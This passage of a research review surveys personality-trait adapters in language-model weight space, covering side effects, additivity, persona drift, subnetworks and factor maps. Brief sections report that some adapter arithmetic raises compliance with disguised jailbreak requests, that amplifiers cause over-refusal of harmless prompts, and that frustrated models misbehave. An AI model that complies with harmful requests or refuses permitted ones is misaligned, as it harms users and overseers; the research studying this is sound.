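All ten Llama adapters shifted their target trait in the intended direction, both on the questionnaire and in the judge's ratings. Each changed its target trait more than any other trait, usually with little loss of general ability.

The table shows the side effects in the ten Qwen adapters, which went through only the first training stage. A judge rated 24 replies from each adapter on a scale from 1 to 7. Each entry is the change in score as a percentage of the largest possible change in that direction, so +60 means the score moved 60% of the way from the base model's score to 7.

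| Adapter | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Emotional stability | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High extraversion | **+64** | +39 | −35 | −12 | −28 |
| Low extraversion | **−21** | −4 | −9 | +27 | −6 |
| High agreeableness | +7 | **+60** | −26 | +19 | −27 |
| Low agreeableness | −11 | **−36** | −10 | +1 | −10 |
| High conscientiousness | −4 | −5 | **+35** | +8 | −8 |
| Low conscientiousness | −20 | −7 | **−48** | −33 | −27 |
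| Low neuroticism | −7 | −8 | −6 | **+10** | −15 |
| High neuroticism | −12 | 0 | −22 | **−26** | −16 |
| High openness | −7 | −6 | −35 | −13 | **+68** |
| Low openness | −4 | −16 | −13 | −5 | **−23** |

Every adapter moved its own trait in the intended direction, and eight of the ten moved that trait more than any other. The low-extraversion adapter raised emotional stability more than it lowered extraversion, perhaps because the judge also rates quiet replies as calm. The low-neuroticism adapter had almost no main effect. Each row is based on only 24 replies from one training run, so the smaller numbers may be noise.

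All eight adapters trained for traits other than conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness, whichever trait and direction they were trained for. Openness also fell with all eight adapters trained for other traits.

### Reversing the sign

In Llama, Baines and colleagues found that subtracting an amplifier suppressed its trait and subtracting a suppressor amplified it.

*OCEAN dials replication (spider plots)* (2026) reports a related test on Qwen3.5-4B. The researcher averaged the adapters for adjectives at the high end of each trait, subtracted the average for the low end, and applied this paired difference at α = 2 and α = −2. All five traits rose with addition and fell with subtraction, but the effect wasn't symmetrical. Agreeableness, for example, moved by +71% and −54% of the available room, and emotional stability by +25% and −57%.

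### Combining adapters

Baines and colleagues report that adapters combine approximately additively. When they combined an adapter that lowers conscientiousness with one that raises extraversion in Llama, each of these two traits ended up close to the level its own adapter produced alone. The other three traits were harder to predict.

The Qwen project found much larger departures from additivity. Across ten mixtures of its five trait directions, the median error of the additive prediction was 53% of the predicted change, or 2.5 times the judge's noise. The two results are compatible if the intended changes add up better than the side effects, as they did in the Llama example. But someone who wants a whole personality also needs to predict the side effects.

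Strong combinations also reduce general ability. Baines and colleagues applied five Llama adapters at once, one per trait, with random coefficients, and tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU. Accuracy usually held up when the coefficients totalled about 2 or less. Above that, losses became much more likely, although they depended on which adapters were combined. Larger models lost less accuracy. Sun and colleagues also found that the same Llama model had trouble following instructions when the total exceeded 2.

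The total of 2 is only a rough guide, because it doesn't measure how far the weights move. Five perpendicular adapters of length 1, each at α = 0.4, have a total of 2 but move the weights only 0.4 × √5, or about 0.9. A single adapter of length 1 at α = 2 moves them by 2. Five adapters that point in similar directions move them by a distance between those two. This variation may be one reason accuracy was hard to predict from the total.

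### How precise is plain scaling?

A trait that rises steadily with α can still miss a particular target score. In *Fusian*, Chen and Pan (2026) measured how far Qwen3-14B missed such targets on the four Myers-Briggs pairs of opposite poles, such as thinking and feeling. A 50-item questionnaire for each pair scored the model from 0% to 100% on the requested pole.

Their own method starts with an ordinary one-sided training run. They saved the LoRA adapter after every training step and scored each one. They then discarded the unstable ones and kept ten with evenly spaced scores. A small neural network takes the requested percentage and chooses ten weights for the mixture

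ΔW = w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + … + w₁₀ΔW₁₀

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded the network when the mixed model's score was close to the requested one.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Correlation with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompt stating a percentage (GPT-5 mini) | 15.0 | 0.35 |
| Plain scaling of one trait vector | 11.4 | 0.62 |
| Saved adapter closest to the request | 10.2 | 0.69 |
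| Learned mixture | 6.8 | 0.88 |

Plain scaling has an average error of 11 points, so it can distinguish a low setting from a high one, but not reliably 60% from 70%. Its performance also varied by trait, with a correlation of 0.84 for both thinking and feeling but −0.15 for intuition, where asking for more of the trait didn't reliably produce more.

The saved adapters help explain why control is difficult, since the score can change unevenly during training. For "feeling", it was 61% after three steps, 51% after six and about 96% by step 38, but it didn't reach 100% until step 119. In a separate test of the method's parts, interpolating between the two nearest adapters gave an error of 10.0 points, compared with 5.0 for the learned mixture.

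However, the learned mixture had an advantage because Chen and Pan used the same questionnaire for its rewards and for the final test, so the network may have learned the quirks of those items. A fairer comparison would calibrate α for plain scaling on one set of questions and test both methods on another. The experiment also covered just one model, and one trait at a time. Its training data was one-sided, so adapters trained on contrasting pairs might scale either more precisely or less precisely than these did.

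### Lower rank and different starting models

Baines and colleagues reduced their trained rank-64 adapters to lower ranks, and the traits remained strong even at rank 1. A rank-1 adapter still has a separate direction in every matrix it changes, so the result doesn't mean that a single direction in the whole network carries the trait. It is unclear whether the reduction removes side effects or adds new ones.

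Another test applied the adapters to models partway between the pretrained Llama and the chat model:

W = W_pretrained + t·(W_chat − W_pretrained) + ΔW_trait

The adapters were trained at t = 1 but still worked at t = 0.25, with only a quarter of the chat vector, so a trait adapter doesn't need the complete assistant persona. Scores got worse below 0.25, but the test could be the cause, since a model with so little chat training may not answer multiple-choice questions properly.

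The procedure itself did not transfer as easily. When the team tried it on a model trained only on text from before 1930, it failed completely at first. They had to rewrite the prompts and trait descriptions in the language of the period, for example by having a job offer arrive by telegram. Only some of the new adapters then produced the intended trait, and the replies were less coherent than those of modern models.

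### Frustration

When it can't solve a problem, Gemma 3 27B produces increasingly desperate text, such as "STOP THIS NIGHTMARE AND HELP". *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) introduced a test for this behaviour, in which the model works on impossible puzzles and a judge rates the frustration in each reply. In three-turn conversations, adding reassuring messages lowered the average rating from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

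Baines and colleagues ran an eight-turn version with their neuroticism adapters. Adding the amplifier increased frustration. Adding the suppressor reduced it, and subtracting the amplifier had a similar effect. The control adapter also changed frustration.

In an eight-turn conversation, one calm reply can make the later turns calmer, so a small change in style may grow. To avoid this, *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) gave a base model and several fine-tuned versions the same conversation histories, all written by the base model. It then measured frustration on a scale from 0 to 10 and how often each model misbehaved.

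| Model | Judged frustration | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.6 | 65% |
| Adapter trained with calm narration | 3.2 | 46% |
| Adapter trained with neutral narration | 4.0 | 48% |

Calmer histories therefore don't fully explain the improvement. But the neutral adapter reduced misbehaviour almost as much as the calm one, despite having a much smaller effect on frustration. Both adapters also reduced misbehaviour after neutral conversations, in which nobody had rejected the model's work. Most of the benefit seems to come from something other than calmness. The neuroticism adapters need the same kind of test before we can attribute better behaviour to lower neuroticism.

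### Harmful requests and false refusals

A trait's effect on safety is hard to predict from its name. Baines and colleagues found that reducing agreeableness in Llama made the model comply with more harmful requests, though one might expect a less agreeable model to refuse more. Their description of agreeableness includes trust and compliance, but also altruism and concern for others, and the altruistic part may matter more here.

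They also used WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals, together with harmless prompts. The agreeableness amplifier reduced harmful compliance but made the model refuse more harmless prompts. The conscientiousness amplifier reduced harmful compliance slightly and hardly changed how often the model refused harmless prompts. No single adapter greatly reduced harmful compliance without also making the model refuse more harmless prompts.

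Adding both amplifiers, with adjusted coefficients, reduced harmful compliance with very little extra refusal. This use of weight arithmetic is promising because it improved the trade-off without another training run. It doesn't yet prove that the two traits work better together. If the mixture used a smaller coefficient for the agreeableness adapter, that adapter might have done nearly as well alone at the same coefficient. The same arithmetic can also make a model less safe, for example by adding the agreeableness suppressor.

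### Drift over a long conversation

A model can slip out of its usual character as a conversation continues. *The Assistant Axis* links this persona drift to conversations about the model's own workings and with emotionally vulnerable users. It also describes activation capping, a remedy that keeps the activations within a fixed range along a chosen direction.

Baines and colleagues compared three ways to reduce openness in Llama, running 20 conversations of 15 turns for each. They chose openness because they guessed that it reflects willingness to play a role.

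| Method | Openness over 15 turns |
|---|---|
| No intervention | Varied widely |
| System prompt | Fell at first, then drifted back to the usual level |
| Activation capping | Fell and stayed stable |
| Adapter | Fell and stayed stable, with slightly more coherent replies than capping |

The adapter's advantage over the prompt makes sense, since the weights stay the same while the prompt becomes a smaller part of the text as it grows. But the team didn't match the strength of the three methods, and a stronger prompt might have lasted longer. They also measured openness rather than harmful behaviour, so it is still unclear whether the adapter prevents drift towards the latter.

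### What the control adapter changes

The control adapter's description contained an instruction not to vary on any of the five traits, but the adapter sometimes had large effects. The clearest case was a test of how often Llama apologises when a user wrongly claims it has made a mistake. The control adapter changed this rate almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did.

Without the control, one would have concluded that agreeableness has a strong effect on false apologies. The better estimate is

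trait effect = (trait adapter − base model) − (control adapter − base model) = trait adapter − control adapter

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the base model apologises in 20% of cases, the control in 45% and the agreeableness amplifier in 50%. The amplifier raises the rate by 30 points, but the control, which has no target trait, raises it by 25, leaving 5 for agreeableness. This assumes that the two effects add up, which they can't do near 0% or 100%. Comparing the amplifier and control at several values of α would be safer.

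An amplifier and a suppressor of the same trait can partly substitute for a missing control. If s is the change they share and t is the change that reverses with the trait, the amplifier's effect is s + t and the suppressor's is s − t. In the Qwen table, the agreeableness amplifier changed conscientiousness by −26 and the suppressor changed it by −10, so s = −18 and t = −8. The shared change therefore accounts for more than two-thirds of the amplifier's apparent effect on conscientiousness.

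This shared part might come from the procedure, or from playing any strong character. A trait-free adapter helps to separate these explanations, but for the one in *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues suggest that the instruction not to vary may itself have changed the model's traits. A second control, trained without any description of a character, would show how much of the change comes from the rest of the pipeline.

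### Looking for the procedure in the weights

Baines and colleagues also looked for the procedure's effect in the weight differences. They treated the ten Llama adapters as points in weight space, with the base model at zero, and used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the 11 points vary most. On the first four components, amplifiers and suppressors lay on opposite sides of the base model. The tenth and last component separated the base model from all ten adapters, so they considered whether it might be a bias introduced by the pipeline.

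However, ten adapters with nothing in common would produce the same result. Suppose they are perpendicular to one another and each has length 1. Along their average direction, every adapter has the coordinate 1/√10, or about 0.32, and the base model has 0. The squared deviations from the mean sum to only 1/11 along this direction, compared with 1 along any direction that distinguishes the adapters from one another. The average direction therefore ranks last in variance and separates the base model from the adapters, even though the adapters share no bias.

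The team shifted the adapters along this component to improve them, but the adapters lost their traits. Subtracting the control adapter's own weight difference would be more direct.

### Traits derived from the model's behaviour

Some of the side effects might arise because human traits fit language models poorly. To look for traits that fit better, Baines and colleagues generated 2,500 conversations of 15 turns between Llama and simulated users of 25 types. After each conversation, the model answered 72 two-option questions. Factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to vary together, found four traits: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution. These partly reappeared when another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered the questions.

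The team then trained an amplifier and a suppressor for initiative, the trait that explained the most variation. The amplifier raised initiative, while the suppressor had a weaker and less specific effect. Both lowered epistemic caution, so the two adapters were not clean opposites even for a trait derived from the model's own behaviour.

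## Whether traits have their own place in weight space

A trait could have its own place in a model's weights by occupying only some of them, such as those of a few layers, or by having its own direction, a pattern of change that may involve every weight. There is little evidence that traits occupy separate weights. Traits do have distinguishable directions, but these overlap, and their arrangement may mostly reflect the training text.

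In a model with only four weights, for example, the weight differences (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) change separate weights. The differences (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) change the same four weights, but their cosine similarity is 0, so each has its own direction. Resetting one weight undoes (1, 0, 0, 0), but undoing (1, 1, 1, 1) while keeping (1, −1, 1, −1) requires subtracting 1 from each of the four weights.

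### Personality subnetworks

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, brought out personalities by deleting weights instead of training them. They start with a small set of questions, answered the way the persona would answer them. Their basic method has three steps:

1. Run the examples through the model and record the average size of each input to every matrix.
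2. Score each weight by multiplying its size by the average size of the input it acts on.
3. In each row of the matrix, keep the weights with the highest scores and set the rest to zero.

The resulting pattern of kept and deleted weights is a mask. Suppose a row has the weights (3, −1, 2) and the mask keeps two of them. If the average inputs on introverted examples are (1, 4, 1), the scores are 3, 4 and 2, so the mask deletes the third weight. If the average inputs on extraverted examples are (1, 1, 2), the scores are 3, 1 and 4, so the mask deletes the second. Another version compares the two opposite personas directly and favours the weights whose inputs differ most between them.

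The best version, with 60% of the weights deleted, gave Llama 2 13B the intended Myers-Briggs type 75% of the time. It needed very few examples. On role-play questions about the series *Friends*, accuracy rose from 29.6% with five examples to 33.7% with 20 and 36.7% with 100.

However, the subnetworks largely overlap. The masks for introverts and extraverts differed by only 1.34% on average, and those for intuition and sensing by 0.75%. The differences were slightly larger in the feed-forward blocks than in attention. Opposite masks delete the same number of weights, so the contrast in personality must come from these small differences. But 1% of a 13-billion-weight model is about 130 million weights. Some types were too similar to separate. The mask for INFJ, for example, produced INFP instead, and the activations for these two types had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in a late layer.

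To find out which parts of a mask matter, Ye and colleagues applied the INFP mask to Llama 3 8B, which otherwise scores as ENFJ, and restored one matrix at a time. Most attention matrices made little difference. Restoring one early feed-forward matrix lowered the number of "perceiving" answers from 15 to 6, back towards the original type. But it did more than undo the mask's effect on that trait, because it also raised "thinking" answers from 3 to 9 out of 20, even though INFP and ENFJ are both "feeling" types.

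Ordinary fine-tuning still worked better than the masks on all three tests where the paper compares them. On power-seeking, for example, Llama 2 13B scored 64% after fine-tuning, 56.5% with the best mask and 41% with a prompt. The masks lowered general knowledge scores by less than two points, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that deleting so many connections could harm fluency, recall or reasoning in ways that coarse benchmarks miss.

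A much smaller intervention can also change personality. *DPN-LE* (Zheng et al., 2026) controls traits by adjusting 0.5% of a model's neurons while it runs, and reports better preserved reasoning. This shows that a few neurons can be enough to steer a trait, but the rest of the network could still contribute to it when nobody intervenes.

### Where 50 persona adapters changed the weights

In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained one LoRA adapter for each of 50 fictional users, using a short life story and about a dozen questions and answers. A persona in this study is therefore a user's history rather than a trait such as extraversion. The adapters could change only the query, key, value and output matrices in attention.

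In Qwen3-4B, the largest changes were in the query matrices of layers 21 to 35, where they reached 1.65 times the background level. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were in the query and output matrices of layers 15 to 31. The pattern hardly varied between users, so the map shows where this kind of training changes a model but shows little about where personas differ.

Deng then set parts of the Qwen adapters to zero and asked questions about facts in the user's history and about things the user had never mentioned. For the latter, the correct answer was to say that the user had not mentioned them.

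| Part of the adapter set to zero | Facts recalled | Missing facts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrices, layers 21–35 | −19.7 points | +33.0 points |
| Query matrices, layers 5–19 | +2.0 points | −3.0 points |
| Value matrices, layers 21–35 | −12.0 points | +18.7 points |

The late query matrices help the model recall facts and also lead it to invent them. The value matrices in the same layers had more than half the effect, so the effect is only partly specific to the query matrices. Deng did not test how these deletions changed writing style, which would have been more relevant to personality.

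A project on the small model Qwen3.5-4B also looked for where personality is located in the weights. The researcher withdrew the page on this work in September 2026 because of a units error, according to *Behaviour and interventions*, an index of the project's results.

### A map of 134 trait adapters

*Investigating LLM Personality in Weight Space* is a researcher's working draft from September 2026, and several of its experiments are still marked as unfinished. The researcher trained a rank-64 adapter for each of 134 adjectives. One hundred come from a standard list by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, which has 20 words for each Big Five trait, such as "warm" and "cold" for agreeableness. The other 34 come from a broader list of personality words.

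For the first training stage, a teacher model described each character and wrote contrasting pairs of answers, as in *Persona Cartography*. All 134 adapters were trained on the same 445 prompts and started from the same random numbers.

Comparing two adapters requires their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. *Weight-space geometry of the 134-adapter zoo* describes a way to calculate it without multiplying out the two full weight differences. For each matrix,

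⟨ΔW₁, ΔW₂⟩ = s² · tr((B₁ᵀB₂)(A₂A₁ᵀ))

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and s is the factor α_LoRA / r, which is 2 for these adapters. The formula follows from two facts. The inner product of two matrices X and Y is tr(XᵀY), and moving the first factor of a product to the end doesn't change the trace:

tr((B₁A₁)ᵀB₂A₂) = tr(A₁ᵀB₁ᵀB₂A₂) = tr(B₁ᵀB₂A₂A₁ᵀ)

Both brackets in the formula are only 64 × 64, however large the original matrix is. Adding the results for all 248 adapted matrices gives the inner product of the two adapters, and dividing that by the product of their norms gives the cosine similarity.

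At rank 1, each bracket is a single number. The earlier toy difference [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] is the column (1, 0) times the row (0.5, 0.5), and [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]] is the same column times the row (0.5, 0). With s = 1, the inner product of the two differences is 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. Dividing by their norms, 0.71 and 0.5, gives a cosine similarity of 0.71, the same as before.

On this measure, adapters for words at the same end of a Big Five trait had an average similarity of 0.24, compared with −0.08 for words at opposite ends. Any weighted sum of adapters is also a weight difference, so the researcher could add any direction on the map to the model and read its replies.

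### Five factors

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying directions that explain why some adapters are similar to each other. With the number set to five, the researcher found these factors:

| Factor | Closest Big Five trait | Congruence |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 0.66 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 0.57 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 0.41 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.54 |
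| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 0.68 |

Congruence measures how closely a factor's links to the adjectives match the expected pattern, where 1 is a perfect match. Psychologists usually call 0.85 a fair match, and all of the factors fall well below that. Two of them divide up human traits differently. Fearful withdrawal combines low emotional stability with introversion, and Arousal combines extraversion with some emotional instability.

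Using five factors was also partly a choice, because a standard test supported either five or nine, depending on the assumed sample size. It takes 20 components to account for half of the variation among the adapters, so the five factors leave out much of what distinguishes one adjective from another.

The choice of axes matters as well. *The 100-trait sweep on Qwen2.5-3B*, the same researcher's earlier study, first found the direction along which its 100 adapters varied most, which ran from words such as "careless" and "sloppy" to words such as "careful" and "helpful". Moving the model towards the careless end produced harmful but coherent replies up to 12.5% of the time, while a control direction at the same strength produced none.

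The researcher then rotated the axes so that each involved fewer adjectives. The rotated axes describe the same adapters, but the general good–bad axis largely disappeared and five factors appeared that matched the Big Five at 0.70 to 0.82. None of these five factors reproduced the pattern of harmful replies when used alone, so the more recognisable axes were not the best for finding that behaviour.

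### What the controls rule out

The project on Qwen3.5-4B has two controls, each with 100 newly trained adapters. In the shuffled control, the researcher swapped the preferred and rejected answers in half of each trait's pairs. This kept the text the same but removed the consistent preference. Factor analysis of these adapters found no factors, so the structure doesn't come from the prompts or the training method alone.

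In the permuted control, the researcher kept each dataset intact but gave it another trait's name. The adapters trained on these datasets produced eight factors, which matched the Big Five labels no better than chance. Relabelling the adapters by their actual training data recovered the original factors, with congruences of 0.98 to 1.00.

This shows that the analysis doesn't find the Big Five under just any set of labels. The near-perfect recovery is less surprising, because the adapters had trained on the same datasets as the originals. The *Geometry* page of *Personality in weight space*, the project's website, reports that 11 components of the map were stronger than in the shuffled control, but none was stronger than in the permuted control. The second result is expected, because renaming the datasets shouldn't weaken any component.

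### The training text has the same structure

Neither control shows whether the map reflects how the model organises personality or how the teacher model wrote about it. The earlier study of Qwen2.5-3B tested this by running the same factor analysis on embeddings of the training answers, again subtracting the rejected answers from the preferred ones. The table gives the best congruence with each Big Five trait.

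| Trait | Adapters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.714 | 0.772 |
| Agreeableness | 0.818 | 0.801 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.740 | 0.746 |
| Emotional stability | 0.704 | 0.593 |
| Intellect (openness) | 0.772 | 0.745 |
| Average | 0.750 | 0.731 |

The weights recovered the Big Five hardly any better than the text did. Results were much the same for a second model, Qwen3-4B, whose adapters averaged 0.742. The researcher concluded that the adapters faithfully encode the structure of their training text, a structure that loosely resembles the Big Five.

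The Big Five came from patterns in how people use English personality words. A teacher model trained on English will have learned those patterns, and adapters trained on its answers could plausibly pick them up. The draft on the 134 adapters reports no comparison with text, so its factors may also come from English word use.

### Agreement with prompted activations

The map also resembles one made without any training. The researcher gave the unmodified Qwen3.5-4B each trait's description as a system prompt, averaged its activations over replies to 64 questions, and subtracted the average without a system prompt. The similarities between traits in these activation differences correlated at 0.70 with the similarities between adapters.

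The researcher then rotated and rescaled one map to fit the other as closely as possible. On the five factors, the fit explained 74% of the variance in the traits' positions, compared with 4% when the traits were shuffled. Each factor in the weights also had a counterpart in the activations, with a correlation of 0.92 for Warmth and 0.81 to 0.83 for the others.

This is good evidence that training and prompting use related representations. However, the same written descriptions served as prompts and guided the training data, so both maps could get their structure from the descriptions. A stronger test would use new, independently written descriptions and new questions.

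### Why two runs of the same trait look unrelated

The researcher retrained 40 of the adapters on the same data but with different random seeds. The two versions of each adapter had a cosine similarity of only about 0.018. LoRA itself produces this low similarity, so it isn't evidence that the two versions learned different things.

If the random starting values in A change little during training, the adapter can respond only to the 64 input directions that A contains, out of 2,560 in the model's main stream of activations. If training without this limit would make the change G, the adapter learns roughly GP, where P removes everything outside those 64 directions.

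With r = 64 and d = 2,560, a random P keeps on average a share r/d of G's squared length. For two independent starts, the inner product of GP₁ and GP₂ averages (r/d)² times G's squared length. The expected cosine similarity is therefore about

(r/d)² / (r/d) = r/d = 64/2,560 = 0.025

By the same reasoning, two different traits with a cosine similarity of 0.4 within one run should have a similarity of about 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.01 between runs. All the similarities shrink by roughly the same factor, so their relative sizes stay about the same.

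The measurements fit this explanation well. The shrinkage factor was 0.0265, close to the predicted 0.025. The same-trait similarity was 0.018, somewhat lower than predicted but more than ten times the value for different traits, about 0.0013. Each of the 40 retrained adapters was closer to its own original than to any of the other 133. The tables of similarities within each run had a correlation of 0.997.

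The earlier 3B study confirms that the starting numbers are responsible. Two adapters for the same trait had an average similarity of 0.855 when only the order of the training data differed, but about 0.013 when the starting numbers differed.

A cosine similarity near zero between two people's LoRA adapters is almost no evidence of whether the adapters do the same thing. It is safer to compare the pattern among several traits, or the effects on activations. For example, Gröger and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and, separately, adapters that only add one constant vector per layer. For traits and other behaviours, the constant part of the LoRA adapter's effect had an average similarity of 0.53 with the separately trained vector, compared with 0.07 for a random adapter. Full fine-tuning also avoids this problem, because it has no randomly initialised A matrix.

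*Weight-space geometry*, an index of the project's findings, reports a result that the explanation doesn't yet cover. Adapters from the project's second training stage shrink by a factor of only 0.116 between runs, which is 4.6 times the predicted factor.

### The direction that all the adapters share

In the second stage, the model trains on its own reflections and conversations in character. The resulting 134 adapters all have a cosine similarity of about 0.39 with one common direction, which accounts for 15% of their squared size. After the first stage, the equivalent share was 8%. If the adapters were perpendicular to each other, only 1/134 of each one's squared size, or 0.7%, would lie along their average direction, so averaging alone does not explain the overlap.

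Adding the second-stage direction to the base model made it speak as a character, instead of giving advice, in 46% of replies, up from 0%. A reply that had begun "Here are a few options for the message" instead began "I feel a sharp tug in my chest right now". Adding a mixture of the same adapters with balanced positive and negative signs did not have this effect.

This resembles the conversational style in Sun and colleagues' trait vectors, and subtracting a persona adapter will remove some of it in the same way. The cause is still uncertain. Any training on a model's own conversations might produce the same direction, and the researcher had planned but not finished a control with no target trait.

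The average of the first-stage adapters had the same effect on the model's style at half the strength. But the two shared directions are perpendicular, because the stages started from different random numbers. Cosine similarity alone would not have shown that they affect style in the same way.

### Matching training data to adapters

A trait's direction can also identify the data that produced it. For small weight changes, an answer y can be scored by u·g(y), where u is an adapter's direction with length 1 and g(y) is the gradient of the log-probability of y. This score is the rate at which the log-probability of y rises as the model moves along u. Data that teaches a trait should score highly on that trait's adapter.

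The researcher scored 40 answer pairs from each trait's dataset against all 134 adapters. Every dataset scored highest on its own adapter. After an adjustment for adapters that generally give high scores, 133 of the 134 still did. The second-highest adapter belonged to the same end of the same Big Five trait in 42% of cases, compared with 12% expected by chance.

The directions are therefore distinct enough for the method to tell apart even closely related adjectives. But each adapter had been trained on the data in question, and the method only had to choose from a known list.

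The score may also help people choose training data. For three target directions, the researcher selected high-scoring examples and trained new adapters on them. After subtracting the effect of randomly selected data, each adapter moved more towards its own target than towards the other two. The test was small, with 16 training steps and eight prompts, and it measured only the adapters' positions on the map, not the model's behaviour.

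### Steering along the factors

Separate directions are useful for control only if moving along one leaves the other traits unchanged. The researcher added each factor to the model and had a judge model rate the replies on all five traits, from 1 to 7. A strength of α = 1 is half the norm of one adapter and α = 2 is a whole adapter, according to the methods notes on *Personality in weight space*, which correct the draft's statement that α is in units of one adapter's size. The table shows the effect of one whole adapter in each direction. Selectivity, reported on the site's *Behaviour* page, is the effect on the factor's own trait divided by the average effect on the other four.

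| Factor | Trait rated | Lowered by | Raised by | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Agreeableness | 2.1 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| Competence | Conscientiousness | 3.5 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Fearful withdrawal | Emotional stability | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Arousal | Extraversion | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Imagination | Intellect (openness) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 4.2 |

Warmth comes closest to an independent control. Fearful withdrawal changed all five ratings by similar amounts, so it barely isolates its trait. Moving towards the low end of any factor lowered both conscientiousness and intellect. This fits the earlier 3B study, where the directions for these two traits had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Extraversion was much more independent in that study, with a similarity of at most 0.23 to any other trait.

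Mixtures are even harder to control. Predictions from simple addition missed their effects by a median of 53% (see the section on two-sided training). The predictions were closer for mixtures whose parts reinforced each other than for those whose parts opposed each other.

The map also failed to predict a new trait. The researcher found a large gap between the adapters and suspected that it represented a disposition with no English name. Adapters trained for three adjectives that seemed to fit, "cavalier", "blasé" and "insouciant", were 66 to 87 degrees from the centre of the gap, further away than some existing adapters. When the researcher steered the model into the gap, the map predicted the resulting ratings no better than it predicted those for a random direction.

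### What reviewers wanted from an AI-written study

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 investigated whether weight changes could separate and control personas. *Persona Cartography* had investigated the same question but was not yet public. The agent had six days and $3,000 of model credits. Researchers who wrote *Persona Cartography* then reviewed the agent's work and rejected it, with a score of 2 out of 6.

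The agent trained weight differences for five traits: formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical. Two of the reviewers' objections apply well beyond that study. The first is that the weight differences had no advantage over activation steering at the same capacity. The reviewers asked what someone could do with the weights but not with an equally powerful activation method.

Kunda and colleagues found weight differences much more effective than steering vectors, but their vectors acted on only one layer. When Gröger and colleagues trained one vector in every layer, the vectors matched LoRA across 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, averaging 74.6% accuracy against LoRA's 74.5%. Weight differences may still be more convenient to store and combine, but that doesn't show that traits have a special place in the weights.

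The reviewers' second objection was about controls. The agent had compared its trait directions with random perpendicular ones, but the reviewers also wanted a comparison with an adapter trained on ordinary instructions, because any fine-tuning might create some of the same structure. The shuffled control in the 134-adapter project is better than a random direction, but shuffling removes any consistent preference from the data. Ordinary instruction data would test whether coherent training with no personality target also produces an adapter close to those for certain traits.

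The reviewers also criticised the hand-picked traits and the main measure, which counted words typical of each trait. Training on formal text makes formal words more common, so this measure could overstate control over the trait. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the paper and had a competing study, which may have made them stricter. Still, Kirgis and colleagues report that the agent's own reviews raised many of the same problems.

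### The case for curved persona geometry

Adding and averaging trait directions assumes that personas lie in a flat space, where the straight line between two personas passes through sensible intermediate ones. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, argue that this assumption is wrong for activations. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on a circle of radius 1, for example, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.71 from the centre, so a path between them that stays on the circle has to bend.

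They gave three chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights about 2,000 character descriptions, including professions and fictional characters, and averaged the activations over 40 questions. The characters varied along an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. They measured the distance between two characters as the shortest route through neighbouring characters, counting movement in rarely used directions as longer.

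They tested this distance by asking which of two characters behaves more like a third:

| Distance measure, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 62.1% |
| Straight line, rescaled by direction | 64.3% |
| Shortest route through neighbours, rescaled | 68.2% |

About a third of the improvement came from rescaling alone, which doesn't require curvature. The rest supports a curved arrangement. The best result is modest, though, because guessing would score 50% and the team chose easy comparisons, in which the less similar character's behaviour was at least three times as far away as the more similar one's.

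The bent path was more useful for steering between pairs of characters when it differed most from the straight line. For those pairs in Llama, the similarity between replies at each intermediate point, which measures how consistent the character was, rose from 0.58 on the straight line to 0.72 on the bent path. When the two paths nearly coincided, the methods performed about equally well. People also rated replies from the bent path as more natural, at 3.82 out of 5 compared with 3.41 for the straight line.

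Xu and colleagues studied activations, so their results don't show that weight space is curved. But because the network is non-linear, moving in a straight line through weight space can produce a curved path through the activations. That could be one reason why a half-strength adapter doesn't always give half of a trait, and why the effects of mixed traits don't sum. One could test this by scaling a trait adapter in small steps and checking whether the model's activations stay close to those of prompted characters.

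## Moving weight differences between models with different pretraining

Adding one model's weight difference to another usually fails if the two models had different pretraining, because weights in the same position can have different functions in each model. Several methods translate the difference first and recover part of the benefit of fine-tuning the second model directly, mostly in image classifiers. No study appears to have moved a personality trait this way.

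### Swapping two hidden units

Two small networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in different orders. Model A has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units. The first unit copies x₁ and the second copies x₂. The output weights are (2, 1), so the output is 2x₁ + x₂. Model B has the same hidden units in the opposite order and output weights (1, 2), so its output is also 2x₁ + x₂.

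The two models behave identically, yet subtracting A's output weights from B's gives (−1, 1). The weight difference between two unrelated models is therefore a poor measure of how differently they behave.

Suppose fine-tuning changes A's output weights from (2, 1) to (3, 1), which makes A respond more strongly to x₁. The weight difference is (1, 0).

| Model | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
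| A | (2, 1) | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| A + difference | (3, 1) | 3x₁ + x₂ |
| B | (1, 2) | 2x₁ + x₂ |
| B + difference | (2, 2) | 2x₁ + 2x₂ |
| B − difference | (0, 2) | 2x₁ |
| B + difference with its entries swapped | (1, 3) | 3x₁ + x₂ |

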